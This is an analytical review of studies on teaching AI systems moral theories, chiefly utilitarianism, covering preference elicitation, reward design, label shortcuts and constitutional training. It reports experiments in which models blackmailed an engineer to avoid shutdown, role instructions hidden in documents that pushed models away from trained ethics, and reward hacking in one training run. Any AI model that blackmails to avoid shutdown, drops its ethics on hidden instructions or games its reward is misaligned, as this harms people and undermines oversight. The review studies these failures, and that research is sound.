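The two methods give systematically different weights to the same health problem. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured three health states both ways with 97 students, then corrected each student's answers for three known tendencies: giving losses more weight than gains, misjudging probabilities, and valuing additional years of life unequally.

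| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Most severe | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Correcting for losses shows how large these effects can be. In the wheelchair example, moving to full health means losing two years of life. If the person counts lost years double, they will refuse to give up a third year even when the trade would do them good. At the point where they stop, the improvement over the eight remaining years equals twice the value of the two lost years. If H is the weight for life in the wheelchair, 8 × (1 − H) = 2 × 2 × H, so H is 0.67 instead of 0.8. Doubling is realistic, since the median student in the 2019 study counted losses twice as heavily as gains.

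Differences of this size can change a utilitarian verdict. Suppose a clinic can either cure three people of the mildest state for one year or give one other person an extra year in full health, which is worth 1. The cure is worth 0.75 by the standard gamble, so the clinic should give the extra year. By the time trade-off, the cure is worth almost exactly 1, so the clinic could choose either. After correction, it is worth about 1.5 by either method, so the clinic should provide the cure.

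The corrected weights from the two methods agree closely, which is encouraging, but both could still be wrong. The correction assumes that people treat life with the health problem as their starting point and measure losses from there. A simpler correction, which assumed a standard formula for each habit, left a significant gap between the methods. The Dutch national weight for the mildest state is 0.876, which is further from the corrected figures than the students' original answers were. Whether counting losses double is a mistake also depends on why people do it. If losing a year really is worse for someone than gaining one is good, a utilitarian should not correct the answer.

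Asking a broader sample doesn't remove the bias. When Lipman and colleagues interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public for the 2022 study, correcting for how people valued losses and future years generally lowered the weights. Participants given the chance to revise their answers also tended to lower them. In *Time trade-off*, Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) report no consensus on how to set up the task and warn that weights from different versions aren't comparable. A developer would have to choose one version and use it throughout.

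The scale also measures health rather than well-being as a whole, so it treats a year in full health as worth 1 to everyone, whether they are lonely or surrounded by friends. This is still more plausible than setting everyone's best and worst options to 1 and 0, since death and full health are at least similar endpoints for different people. The scale suits serious matters better than small ones, because hardly anyone could say what risk of death they would accept to avoid a sour apple. For everyday scenarios, trading minutes of an ordinary day might work better, but this would need testing.

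### Do questions of fact and questions of right get different answers?

Separating the two questions is useful only if people answer them differently. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants, who did not see the rule, said whether each feature was present, and a program recorded a violation if they found any of the three. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each group gave 20 judgements per item, on 2,000 items per rule.

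The factual answers produced more violations under all four rules, although the two procedures should logically agree, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what setting the judgements were for, such as whether a meal was healthy and wholesome, didn't remove the difference.

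Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on factual labels predicted more violations than people found when they judged violations directly. Their accuracy fell by as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, and they recommend training on direct judgements if a system is meant to reproduce human judgement.

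A developer who wants a program to follow a moral theory has the opposite aim. The theory determines what follows from the facts, so leniency towards the accused is an error unless the theory calls for it. On this reading, the study supports asking raters about well-being and leaving the verdict to the program. But it doesn't show that the factual answers were more accurate, because Balagopalan and colleagues didn't measure the sugar in the meals. Also, none of the rules was utilitarian, and judging how much someone suffers is much harder than spotting a large dog.

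The study also suggests that moral questions can affect what people report as fact. After judging whether a rule had been violated, participants reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who had seen no rule. Asking for the facts first may not solve this, since a smaller check found that changing the order made no significant difference to judgements of violation. A developer who wants unbiased estimates of how badly each pedestrian would be hurt should probably get them from people who haven't been asked which way the car ought to turn.

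## Can a system be trained on the theory itself?

If raters supply only facts about well-being, something else has to turn those facts into verdicts. A separate program can do this whenever the system has to choose, or a developer can train the system on the theory's own verdicts, so that no rater's opinion of right and wrong enters the training. Mbrice and colleagues did something like this with the version of their driving system that peaked at about 90% agreement with the utilitarian answer key.

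Researchers have tried writing a theory as a reward formula, labelling cases with a theory's verdicts, and training models on texts that explain values. Each method changes what systems do, sometimes a great deal. It is much less clear that any system has learned a theory rather than something that gives the same answers on the test cases.

Attempts to train systems on moral theories predate chatbots. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed several dozen papers, most of which built ethics into the reward. About a dozen drew on consequentialism and a similar number on deontology. Only four drew on virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express and is hard to write as a formula. Many of the tasks were simple. In two papers, for example, the system played a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical.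 Researchers usually compared their ethical system with one that had no ethics. That comparison can show that the reward had an effect, but not that the system follows one theory rather than another.

### Rewards computed from payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model to play the game repeatedly, using moral rewards that a program could calculate from the players' moves. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward is −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated on the previous move, and zero otherwise.

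The table shows both rewards for a typical version of the game, assuming that the other player cooperated last time.

| This round | Payoff to the model | Payoff to the other player | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the model cooperates | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

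Cooperating earns 2 more than defecting under the utilitarian reward, whatever the other player does. The deontological reward penalises defection here, but if the other player had defected last time, the last column would be zero throughout and the model could retaliate without penalty. The two theories therefore differ in how they treat someone who has just defected.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games, and some of the moral behaviour carried over. But the utilitarian model still cooperated in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4, for a total of 8, and mutual cooperation gives each only 1, for a total of 2. Over many rounds, a utilitarian would try to move both players to mutual defection, though cooperating in a single round might be defensible, since a player who is sure the other will cooperate may do best to cooperate too. In the training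 game, cooperating had always produced the higher total, so the model could earn full reward by learning to cooperate without learning to compare totals.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training a language model on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. The effect depended on the game, and appeared when the training used repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Utilitarians and deontologists would both favour fewer harmful actions, so this result doesn't show which theory the model is closer to.

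### Choices worked out from a utility function

A developer can also calculate the right choices in advance and train a model to imitate them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. They trained one copy of the model on 400 examples of self-interested choices and another on 400 examples of "Kantian" choices, which give equal weight to the player's own expected payoff and to the payoff that player would get if the other player followed the same strategy.

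In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. The player is equally likely to move first or second, and expects 28% of people to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate even after a defection. A self-interested player who moves first should cooperate, because

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, while defecting gives 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7.

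When moving second, the same player should always defect, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

The Kantian player also takes into account what would happen if both players used the same strategy. If both cooperate first and return cooperation, each gets 81. If both cooperate first but betray a cooperator, each gets 34 half the time and 90 half the time, an average of 62. The Kantian player returns cooperation because doing so lowers its own expected payoff by only about 1.5. Lu and colleagues didn't train a utilitarian model, but the same payoffs show what a player maximising the total would do.

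| Situation | Self-interested | Kantian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| After the other cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| After the other defects | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The utilitarian cooperates even with a defector because the total is then 124 instead of 76.

The trained models only partly followed their formulas. In five of six test games, the Kantian model always returned cooperation. In the sixth, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, but a mixture of cooperation and betrayal would have averaged 50, and the model returned cooperation only 32% of the time. It was responding to the payoffs as its formula implies, which a fixed habit of cooperating would not explain. The self-interested model always cooperated when it moved first, even in the sixth game, where defecting was worth more than cooperating (23.3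 against 19.8) under the beliefs used in training. Lu and colleagues suggest that cooperation was the best first move in too many of its training examples.

They also had pairs of models set prices as competing sellers, in three runs of 300 rounds for each condition. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. A Kantian seller should charge more than the competitive price, because both sellers earn more if both charge more. But when the prompt encouraged competition, the Kantian models charged 1.44 on average, slightly less than the self-interested models. Lu and colleagues regard this as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula they used to train the models implies the opposite. The models may have learned something vaguer, such as a preference for fairness.

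The driving dilemmas were less informative. Both trained models said that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but so did GPT-4o before the extra training. When asked about buying a car to ride in with a family member, the self-interested model rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100. It rated a car that protects its passengers at zero, although a self-interested buyer would have preferred that car.

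### Decisions labelled with a theory's verdicts

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the games Tennant and colleagues used for testing were too similar to the training game to show that a theory had carried over. An and Du trained on written dilemmas instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each of 680 two-option dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an option each time. These labels depend on one language model's interpretation of each theory, so the supervision is direct only in the sense that no person gave a moral opinion.

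The three theories disagreed in 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and kept 50 for testing. The model earned 3 points for choosing the option its target theory favoured and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory, such as those on a list of utilitarian terms. These extra points were too few to make a wrong choice score higher than a right one. But because training rewarded the vocabulary directly, utilitarian-sounding explanations from the trained model are weak evidence that it reasons as a utilitarian.

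On the test dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and didn't improve, which An and Du attribute to the model's already leaning that way. The figure of 0.964 does not mean that the model agreed with the utilitarian labels 96.4% of the time. If s is the share of dilemmas in which the model's choice matches a theory's label, then

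score for a theory = exp(s/τ) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over the three theories).

The scores of the three theories always add up to 1, so each measures how far the model favours one theory over the others. The temperature τ sets how much a difference in agreement affects the score. The same 0.96 can come from very different levels of agreement:

| Temperature | Matches utilitarian labels | Matches deontological labels | Matches virtue labels | Utilitarian score |
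|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 28% | 32% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 10% | 19% | 0.96 |

An and Du also report each model's best test score from any point in training, which somewhat overstates the results. This matters more for deontology, whose score peaked halfway through training and then fell, than for utilitarianism, whose score was highest at the end.

A more serious problem is that the order of the options reveals much of the answer. The first option was the deontological choice in 74.7% of the 680 dilemmas and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%. This difference of about 110 dilemmas must come entirely from the 171 in which the theories disagree. In those 171, a model that always chose the second option without reading anything would match the utilitarian labels about 64 percentage points more often than the deontological labels and, by the same reasoning, about 51 points more often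 than the virtue labels. At a temperature of 0.15, these gaps would give the model a utilitarian score of about 0.96.

This doesn't prove that the trained model took the shortcut. The 50 test dilemmas may have had a different mix, and the deontological model can't have chosen the first option every time, because its utilitarian score would then have been much lower than the 0.265 it got. A related shortcut, choosing whichever option sounds more drastic, would be harder to spot. In one of An and Du's examples, the first option is to refuse to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, and the second is to kill him. A model that had learned this shortcut would get that one right too.

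### Does the training survive a change of role?

Even a system that has learned a theory might abandon it when someone tells it to act as a different character. This can happen without the user's knowledge if the instruction is hidden in a document the system reads. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested this on language models he had trained. He trained some with a deontological reward like Tennant and colleagues', and others with a score from another language model that judged how well they reasoned in deontological terms.

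Singh used 30 scenarios with four choices each, and rated every choice for harm, deception and similar faults on a scale from 0 to 1. When prompts told the largest untrained model to adopt a role that worked against its ethics, the average fault score of its choices rose by 0.162. After training on judged reasoning, the rise was only 0.031. In a larger test with 205 scenarios, training with random rewards brought no improvement, so the protection came from what the reward encouraged, not from the extra training itself. Asking the model to play a named fictional character still often led it to make less ethical choices.

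The same training lowered the large model's accuracy on 200 questions about common-sense morality and duty from 78% to 66.5%. This is odd for a model that is supposed to have learned a theory of duty, though the loss may have been mainly on the common-sense questions. It is also unclear what the model learned from the game, because it already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, and in one version of the training the deontological reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers.

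The test has another limitation for a utilitarian developer. One role prompt instructed the model to put practical outcomes above moral principles, and Singh counts resistance to that prompt as success. This makes sense for a deontological model, but a utilitarian model that resisted the prompt might be failing to apply utilitarianism.

### Texts that explain values

Anthropic has tried teaching its Claude models reasons as well as verdicts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional test cases in which a model can achieve a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took this kind of unethical action in 22% of trials.

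They first trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant made the right choice, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant discussing its values and obligations, the rate fell to about 3%. These examples came from a model that had received additional instructions, so they may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is hard to explain if only the correct choice mattered.

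A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, though they did not resemble the test. In each, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broad audit of its behaviour than models trained on cases like the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the model behaved badly 19% of the time.

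In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also behaved better, which suggests they were doing more than memorising it. But a model could still give one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it itself believes.

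These results do not show that a developer could teach utilitarianism this way, because the constitution is not a theory that decides each case by a formula. In one example, the trained model refuses to blackmail the engineer because a worthy goal doesn't justify every means of pursuing it, whereas a utilitarian would want to know how much good the goal would do. The method might work just as well with documents explaining utilitarianism, but someone would have to test this.

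A model can also do well on one test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try.

### What the formula leaves open

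The rules of a game specify every payoff, but outside games a utilitarian formula is incomplete until someone specifies the consequences of each action, whose welfare counts, and the period over which to add up that welfare.

A system that has learned the correct moral formula can still act wrongly if it misjudges consequences. Suppose a car can swerve, which will certainly kill one person, or stay on course, which may kill five. If the chance that the five will die is p, the expected number of deaths from staying on course is 5p, so the car should swerve only if p is above 20%. A car that estimates p at 30% when it is really 10% will swerve and kill one person, although the expected number of deaths from staying on course was only 0.5. More training on the utilitarian formula won't correct the car's estimate of p.

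Leaving people out of the sum can be just as damaging. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward adds up the payoffs of the two players, which is right for a game that affects nobody else. But the sellers in Lu and colleagues' market also affect their customers. The table applies the same idea to that market. The customers' gain is the standard economic measure of how much more the goods are worth to them than they pay.

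| Price | Sellers' joint profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

A reward that adds up only the sellers' payoffs is larger at the higher price, but including the customers' payoffs makes it larger at the lower price. A system trained on the sellers' payoffs alone would look cooperative, and its reward would have the same form as a utilitarian one. Both totals measure money, not well-being. Whoever designs the reward must also decide whether to count animals and people who don't yet exist, and utilitarians disagree about some of these decisions.

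The time horizon matters because reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a policy lowers well-being by 10 units now and raises it by 1 unit a year for the next 30 years, for a net gain of 20. If the system stops counting after five years, it calculates a net loss of 5. If it counts all 30 years but multiplies the weight by 0.9 each year, the benefits come to about 8.6, which is still a net loss. Classical utilitarianism gives a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. Engineers discount later rewards for practical reasons, such as keeping the learning stable, so a developer could easily depart from the theory without intending to.

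### The theory or the pattern of its labels?

A system that matches utilitarian labels on 95% of dilemmas it has never seen may still not have learned utilitarianism. A model trained on thousands of answers may well learn a shortcut that lets it answer correctly without reading the question, and the shortcut will also work on new dilemmas if they come from the same source as the training set. Teachers can take correct answers as evidence that students understand a theory partly because students rarely find such shortcuts.

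The labels alone can't rule this out, because any finite set of verdicts fits many different rules. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, both consistent with those examples, depending on which documents they were trained on.

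To tell whether a model has learned the theory, a developer needs cases where the theory and the likely shortcuts give different answers. Consider a model that chooses to kill one person to save five when this is the second of two options. At least three rules would produce that choice, and small changes to the case separate them:

| Case | Utilitarian | Always choose the second option | Always choose the drastic option |
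|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or kill one to save five | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Kill one to save five, or refuse | Kill | Refuse | Kill |
| Refuse, or kill five to save one | Refuse | Kill | Kill |

A fuller test would change one feature of a case at a time. Some changes should make no difference to a utilitarian, such as the order of the options, the nationality of the victims, or whether the harm comes from acting or not acting. Others should change the verdict at a particular threshold. If killing one person has only some chance of saving five others, a utilitarian who counts only these lives would do it when the chance is above 20%. A model that had only learned to approve of sacrifices would still kill at 5%, and one that had kept a prohibition on killing would refuse even at 100%. The test is most demanding when the training data contain no cases of that kind, for example when every outcome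 in training was certain.

By this standard, Lu and colleagues' Kantian model did fairly well when the payoffs changed within a familiar game, but badly when the game became a market. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model failed when cooperation no longer produced the higher total payoff. An and Du could run the simplest version of the test on their existing model by reversing the two options in each of the 50 dilemmas.

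A model that has learned the theory might still give a wrong answer because it has misjudged the facts, as a committed utilitarian can. The developer can avoid this by stating the outcomes and their probabilities in each case. Alternatively, the developer can ask the model to predict the consequences before it chooses, then check whether its choice follows from those predictions.

Correct answers to written dilemmas would not be enough either, because a system may give a theory's verdict when asked but act differently when it has a task to finish. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tested what models did when they had a goal and the means to pursue it. A utilitarian version of this test would give the system an ordinary job with its own goal, where a less obvious action would do more good for people not mentioned in the job description.

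## Can raters, human or machine, be instructed to apply the theory?

A developer who wants utilitarian labels could ask raters directly which of two actions utilitarianism recommends, regardless of their own views. Mbrice and colleagues instead asked their two raters which trajectory was "more ethically appropriate", so the raters may have departed from the utilitarian answer key only because nobody had asked them to follow it.

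Detailed instructions can greatly change the labels that people and language models give. It is less clear that either applies utilitarianism reliably when the theory conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give.

### Asking for a rule instead of an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own opinions, as a survey does, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, and so does a developer who wants to teach a model a moral theory. Röttger and colleagues warn that instructions that do neither produce data that represent no one's view in particular.

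They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is low in the first row because the raters used one label for most posts and so would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

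The second row is the most relevant to moral theories. Raters given a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and the disagreements in both groups were about mostly the same posts. Telling raters that the right act produces the greatest total well-being might therefore change very little. They would probably also need guidance on how to compare injuries with deaths, how to treat uncertain outcomes, and whether it matters that a harm comes from swerving (under utilitarianism, it doesn't).

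High agreement doesn't show that raters applied the guidelines correctly, since they could all make the same mistake. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, people who judged violations with the rule in front of them were more lenient than the rule implied. But disagreement is more informative under prescriptive instructions, because it means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap.

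To tell which, it would help to know what each rater was thinking. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they used, and proposes that they do so for every item. In the driving task, raters could also record how many people they expected each action to kill. The developer could then separate raters who miscounted from raters who counted correctly and chose the deadlier action anyway.

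Very good guidelines would make raters partly redundant. If the rule is to minimise casualties and the scenario lists the casualties, a program can apply the rule without error. Raters are more useful when someone has to judge what the consequences would be. Even then, their agreement would not show how much better one action was than another.

### Training people to choose by a particular rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. They taught participants how a vehicle scored points as it moved around a grid, then showed them pairs of short clips of the vehicle and had them choose one from each pair.

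People who know the scoring can still choose between clips in different ways. Suppose a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. One clip shows three moves straight towards the goal, for −3 points. Another shows three moves that collect a coin but leave the vehicle eleven moves from the goal, for −2 points. Someone who adds up the points in each clip (its "partial return") prefers the second, but someone who looks at how much each clip's moves lower the best possible final score (its "regret") prefers the first, because the detour lowers that score from 40 to 37.

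The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by displaying each clip's partial return or regret, teaching people to calculate it, or changing only the question they asked. The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether a reward function learned from the group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often.

| Intervention | People in the group | Choices closer to the intended rule? | Better learned reward? |
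|---|---|---|---|
| Display partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach partial return, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach regret, then switch to a new game | 10 | No | Yes |
| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Ask which path reflects "better decision-making" | 9 | Not clearly | Yes |

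Displaying the numbers worked well, although nobody told participants to use them. The smaller experiments are harder to interpret. In one, participants' choices followed the rule more closely but the learned reward got worse, and in another, the reward improved without a measurable change in choices. Each group had about ten people, so some of this could be chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who learned to calculate regret and then learned a new game were tired, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating.

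Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to make people consider the expected value of where the vehicle ended up instead moved them significantly towards regret. A utilitarian developer would need to word questions about outcomes carefully, because they may lead raters to judge a swerve by how it turned out instead of by the risks beforehand.

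These results carry over to moral cases only in part. Everyone in the experiments had learned the same scoring system and had no reason to object to it, and the researchers wanted to change how people expressed a goal, not the goal itself. A rater who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge would have to report a verdict they reject when applying utilitarianism. Raters may be able to do this, just as an atheist can explain what a religion forbids. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm, though they had chosen the norm themselves.

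Fatigue probably carries over better. Estimating the expected well-being of everyone an action affects is much harder than counting coins, and raters who find it too hard may go back to their own opinions. Showing estimates of the consequences next to each option would reduce their work.

### Would philosophers do better?

Moral philosophers already know what utilitarianism is, so a developer might expect them to need less instruction. Some philosophers also defend the use of intuitions about cases by arguing that experts' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence.

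In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether philosophers give steadier answers than other people. They varied the order in which people saw moral scenarios, including pairs that differed in whether someone caused harm by acting or by not acting. The order has no bearing on what is right in either case, but it changed people's judgements, about as much for professional philosophers as for the two comparison groups. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone who saw the switch case before the footbridge case might endorse a principle that they would have rejected after seeing the cases in the reverse order.

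In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers added a choice between responses to a disease, with the same outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were no less affected by the wording or the order than other academics. Making them wait and consider different ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problem or self-reported expertise.

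A utilitarian who followed the theory would ignore both order and wording, so these results are evidence against hiring philosophers and relying on their intuitions. They are weaker evidence against instructing philosophers to apply the theory, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people for their own judgements. Asking what act utilitarianism implies about the footbridge case is more like an exam question, and a philosopher whose own opinions are inconsistent could still answer it correctly every time.

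A developer can cancel much of the order effect by showing each rater the cases in a different order. The wording needs more care, because if every scenario describes outcomes as deaths, all the raters will share any bias this causes.

### Replacing raters with a written constitution

In AI feedback, a language model produces the preference labels. Language models don't get tired, and a developer can give them the full guidelines for every comparison. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used AI feedback to train a chatbot to avoid harm without human labels of which answers were harmful. They wrote a list of principles for this, which they called a constitution.

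In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, for example by asking for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The researchers then instruct the same chatbot to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer to fix the problem. They do this four times, drawing again each time. In the Wi-Fi example, the original answer recommends an app, and the rewritten one explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. Finally, the researchers train a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

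In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the judge, is given the conversation, both answers and one principle, and picks the better answer. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each answer, so a label can be 80% for one answer and 20% for the other. They combined 182,831 of these labels on harmfulness with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, fitted a reward model to them, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

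Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it rarely dodged a question. Too much training made it harsh, or prone to adding stock reassurances to its answers. Changing the number of principles in the first stage did not clearly affect how harmless the rewritten answers were. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking only for a rewrite worked nearly as well, and many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. A sensible criticism is therefore weak evidence that the principle improved the answer.

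Replacing the 16 principles with utilitarian ones would be easy, but the labels would still not measure differences in well-being. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason before answering, its labels were all close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%. The limit is a reasonable way to keep training stable, but it also caps the score gap that a single comparison supports at ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even if one answer would save a thousand lives.

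*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes training a separate preference model for each moral principle. This would let a developer see which principle an answer violates. But the developer has to weight the scores to combine them, and a utilitarian would want each principle to count only to the extent that following it affects well-being.

### A constitution for utilitarianism

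A participant in a course on AI safety tried the first stage of this method with utilitarian principles. ChatGPT drafted ten, and the participant cut them to five. A small chatbot trained only to be helpful answered harmful and everyday prompts. A larger one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then criticised and rewrote each answer three times. The participant trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results and read its answers to 150 new prompts.

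Most of the model's answers used utilitarian reasoning, though some were evasive and a few appealed to other values, such as individual rights. One answer was that a shelter might be justified in killing a healthy dog to make room for abused ones if this improved other dogs' well-being enough. The answer about whether to tolerate a drug cartel that funds orphanages repeated two sentences about helping the children and helping the police.

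The project shows that a constitution can give a model utilitarian vocabulary, but not that the model reaches utilitarian verdicts, because nobody worked out what the theory implied for the 150 prompts. One training answer, about living in a city or a suburb, began as an attempt to quantify happiness but gave no figures. Many of the other answers would suit almost any moral view. For example, utilitarianism usually recommends refusing to explain how to build a bomb, but chatbot developers also train their models to refuse.

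The participant thought that most people would find almost all the answers acceptable, and recognised that this could be a bad sign. Strict utilitarianism has some very unpopular implications. If they never appear in the answers, the model may have learned a milder view from the chatbot that rewrote its training answers.

### Five theories and a failed training run

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tried the full method on five approaches to ethics, using the ETHICS dataset. They first fine-tuned a fairly small language model, Flan-T5-XL, on labelled examples. Separately, they took explanations of moral answers written by two other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2, and had Gemini pick the one that better fitted the theory. They trained a small reward model for each theory on these choices, then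 used reinforcement learning to train Flan-T5-XL to score well. In a second version, a large language model scored the answers directly. The table shows how often each version of Flan-T5-XL matched the dataset's labels.

| Theory | Untrained | Fine-tuned on labels | Reinforcement learning, reward model | Reinforcement learning, direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
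| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The 96.9% for utilitarianism is misleading. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found that the position of an option in these examples revealed the answer, which didn't happen with the other theories. A model could score very well by learning which position was usually correct, without learning anything about well-being. The untrained model's 33% is below the 50% that guessing between two options should give. That model often produced incoherent or irrelevant text, so a third of its responses may have been unusable and the rest little better than guesses.

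The reward models' scores may not show that they learned the moral theories. They were credited with picking the better explanation 64% of the time for utilitarianism and up to 94% for justice. But in every test pair, the "better" explanation came from Gemini and the "worse" one from Llama 2, so a reward model could pass by recognising Gemini's style. For justice and virtue ethics, the reward models actually chose Llama 2's explanations, 94% and 71% of the time. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues noticed that these were more detailed and reversed the scores, counting the preference for detail as success, though a reward model could have that preference without having learned anything about justice.

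They attribute the failure of reinforcement learning to a mismatch between the reward models and Flan-T5-XL. The reward models had learned to score explanations by the standard of Gemini's, and their low scores for even good answers from Flan-T5-XL led it to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. They suggest that a larger model might have learned more.

This explanation has trouble with the study's own figures. Flan-T5-XL had already reached 78.6% on virtue ethics, so it was capable of giving those answers. A model too small to match Gemini might fail to improve, but that doesn't explain why it got so much worse. Low scores shouldn't matter much either, because training depends mainly on which answers score higher than others. And a model that hacks its reward should score well on it. The researchers also compared answers using the reward models themselves,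 with these results:

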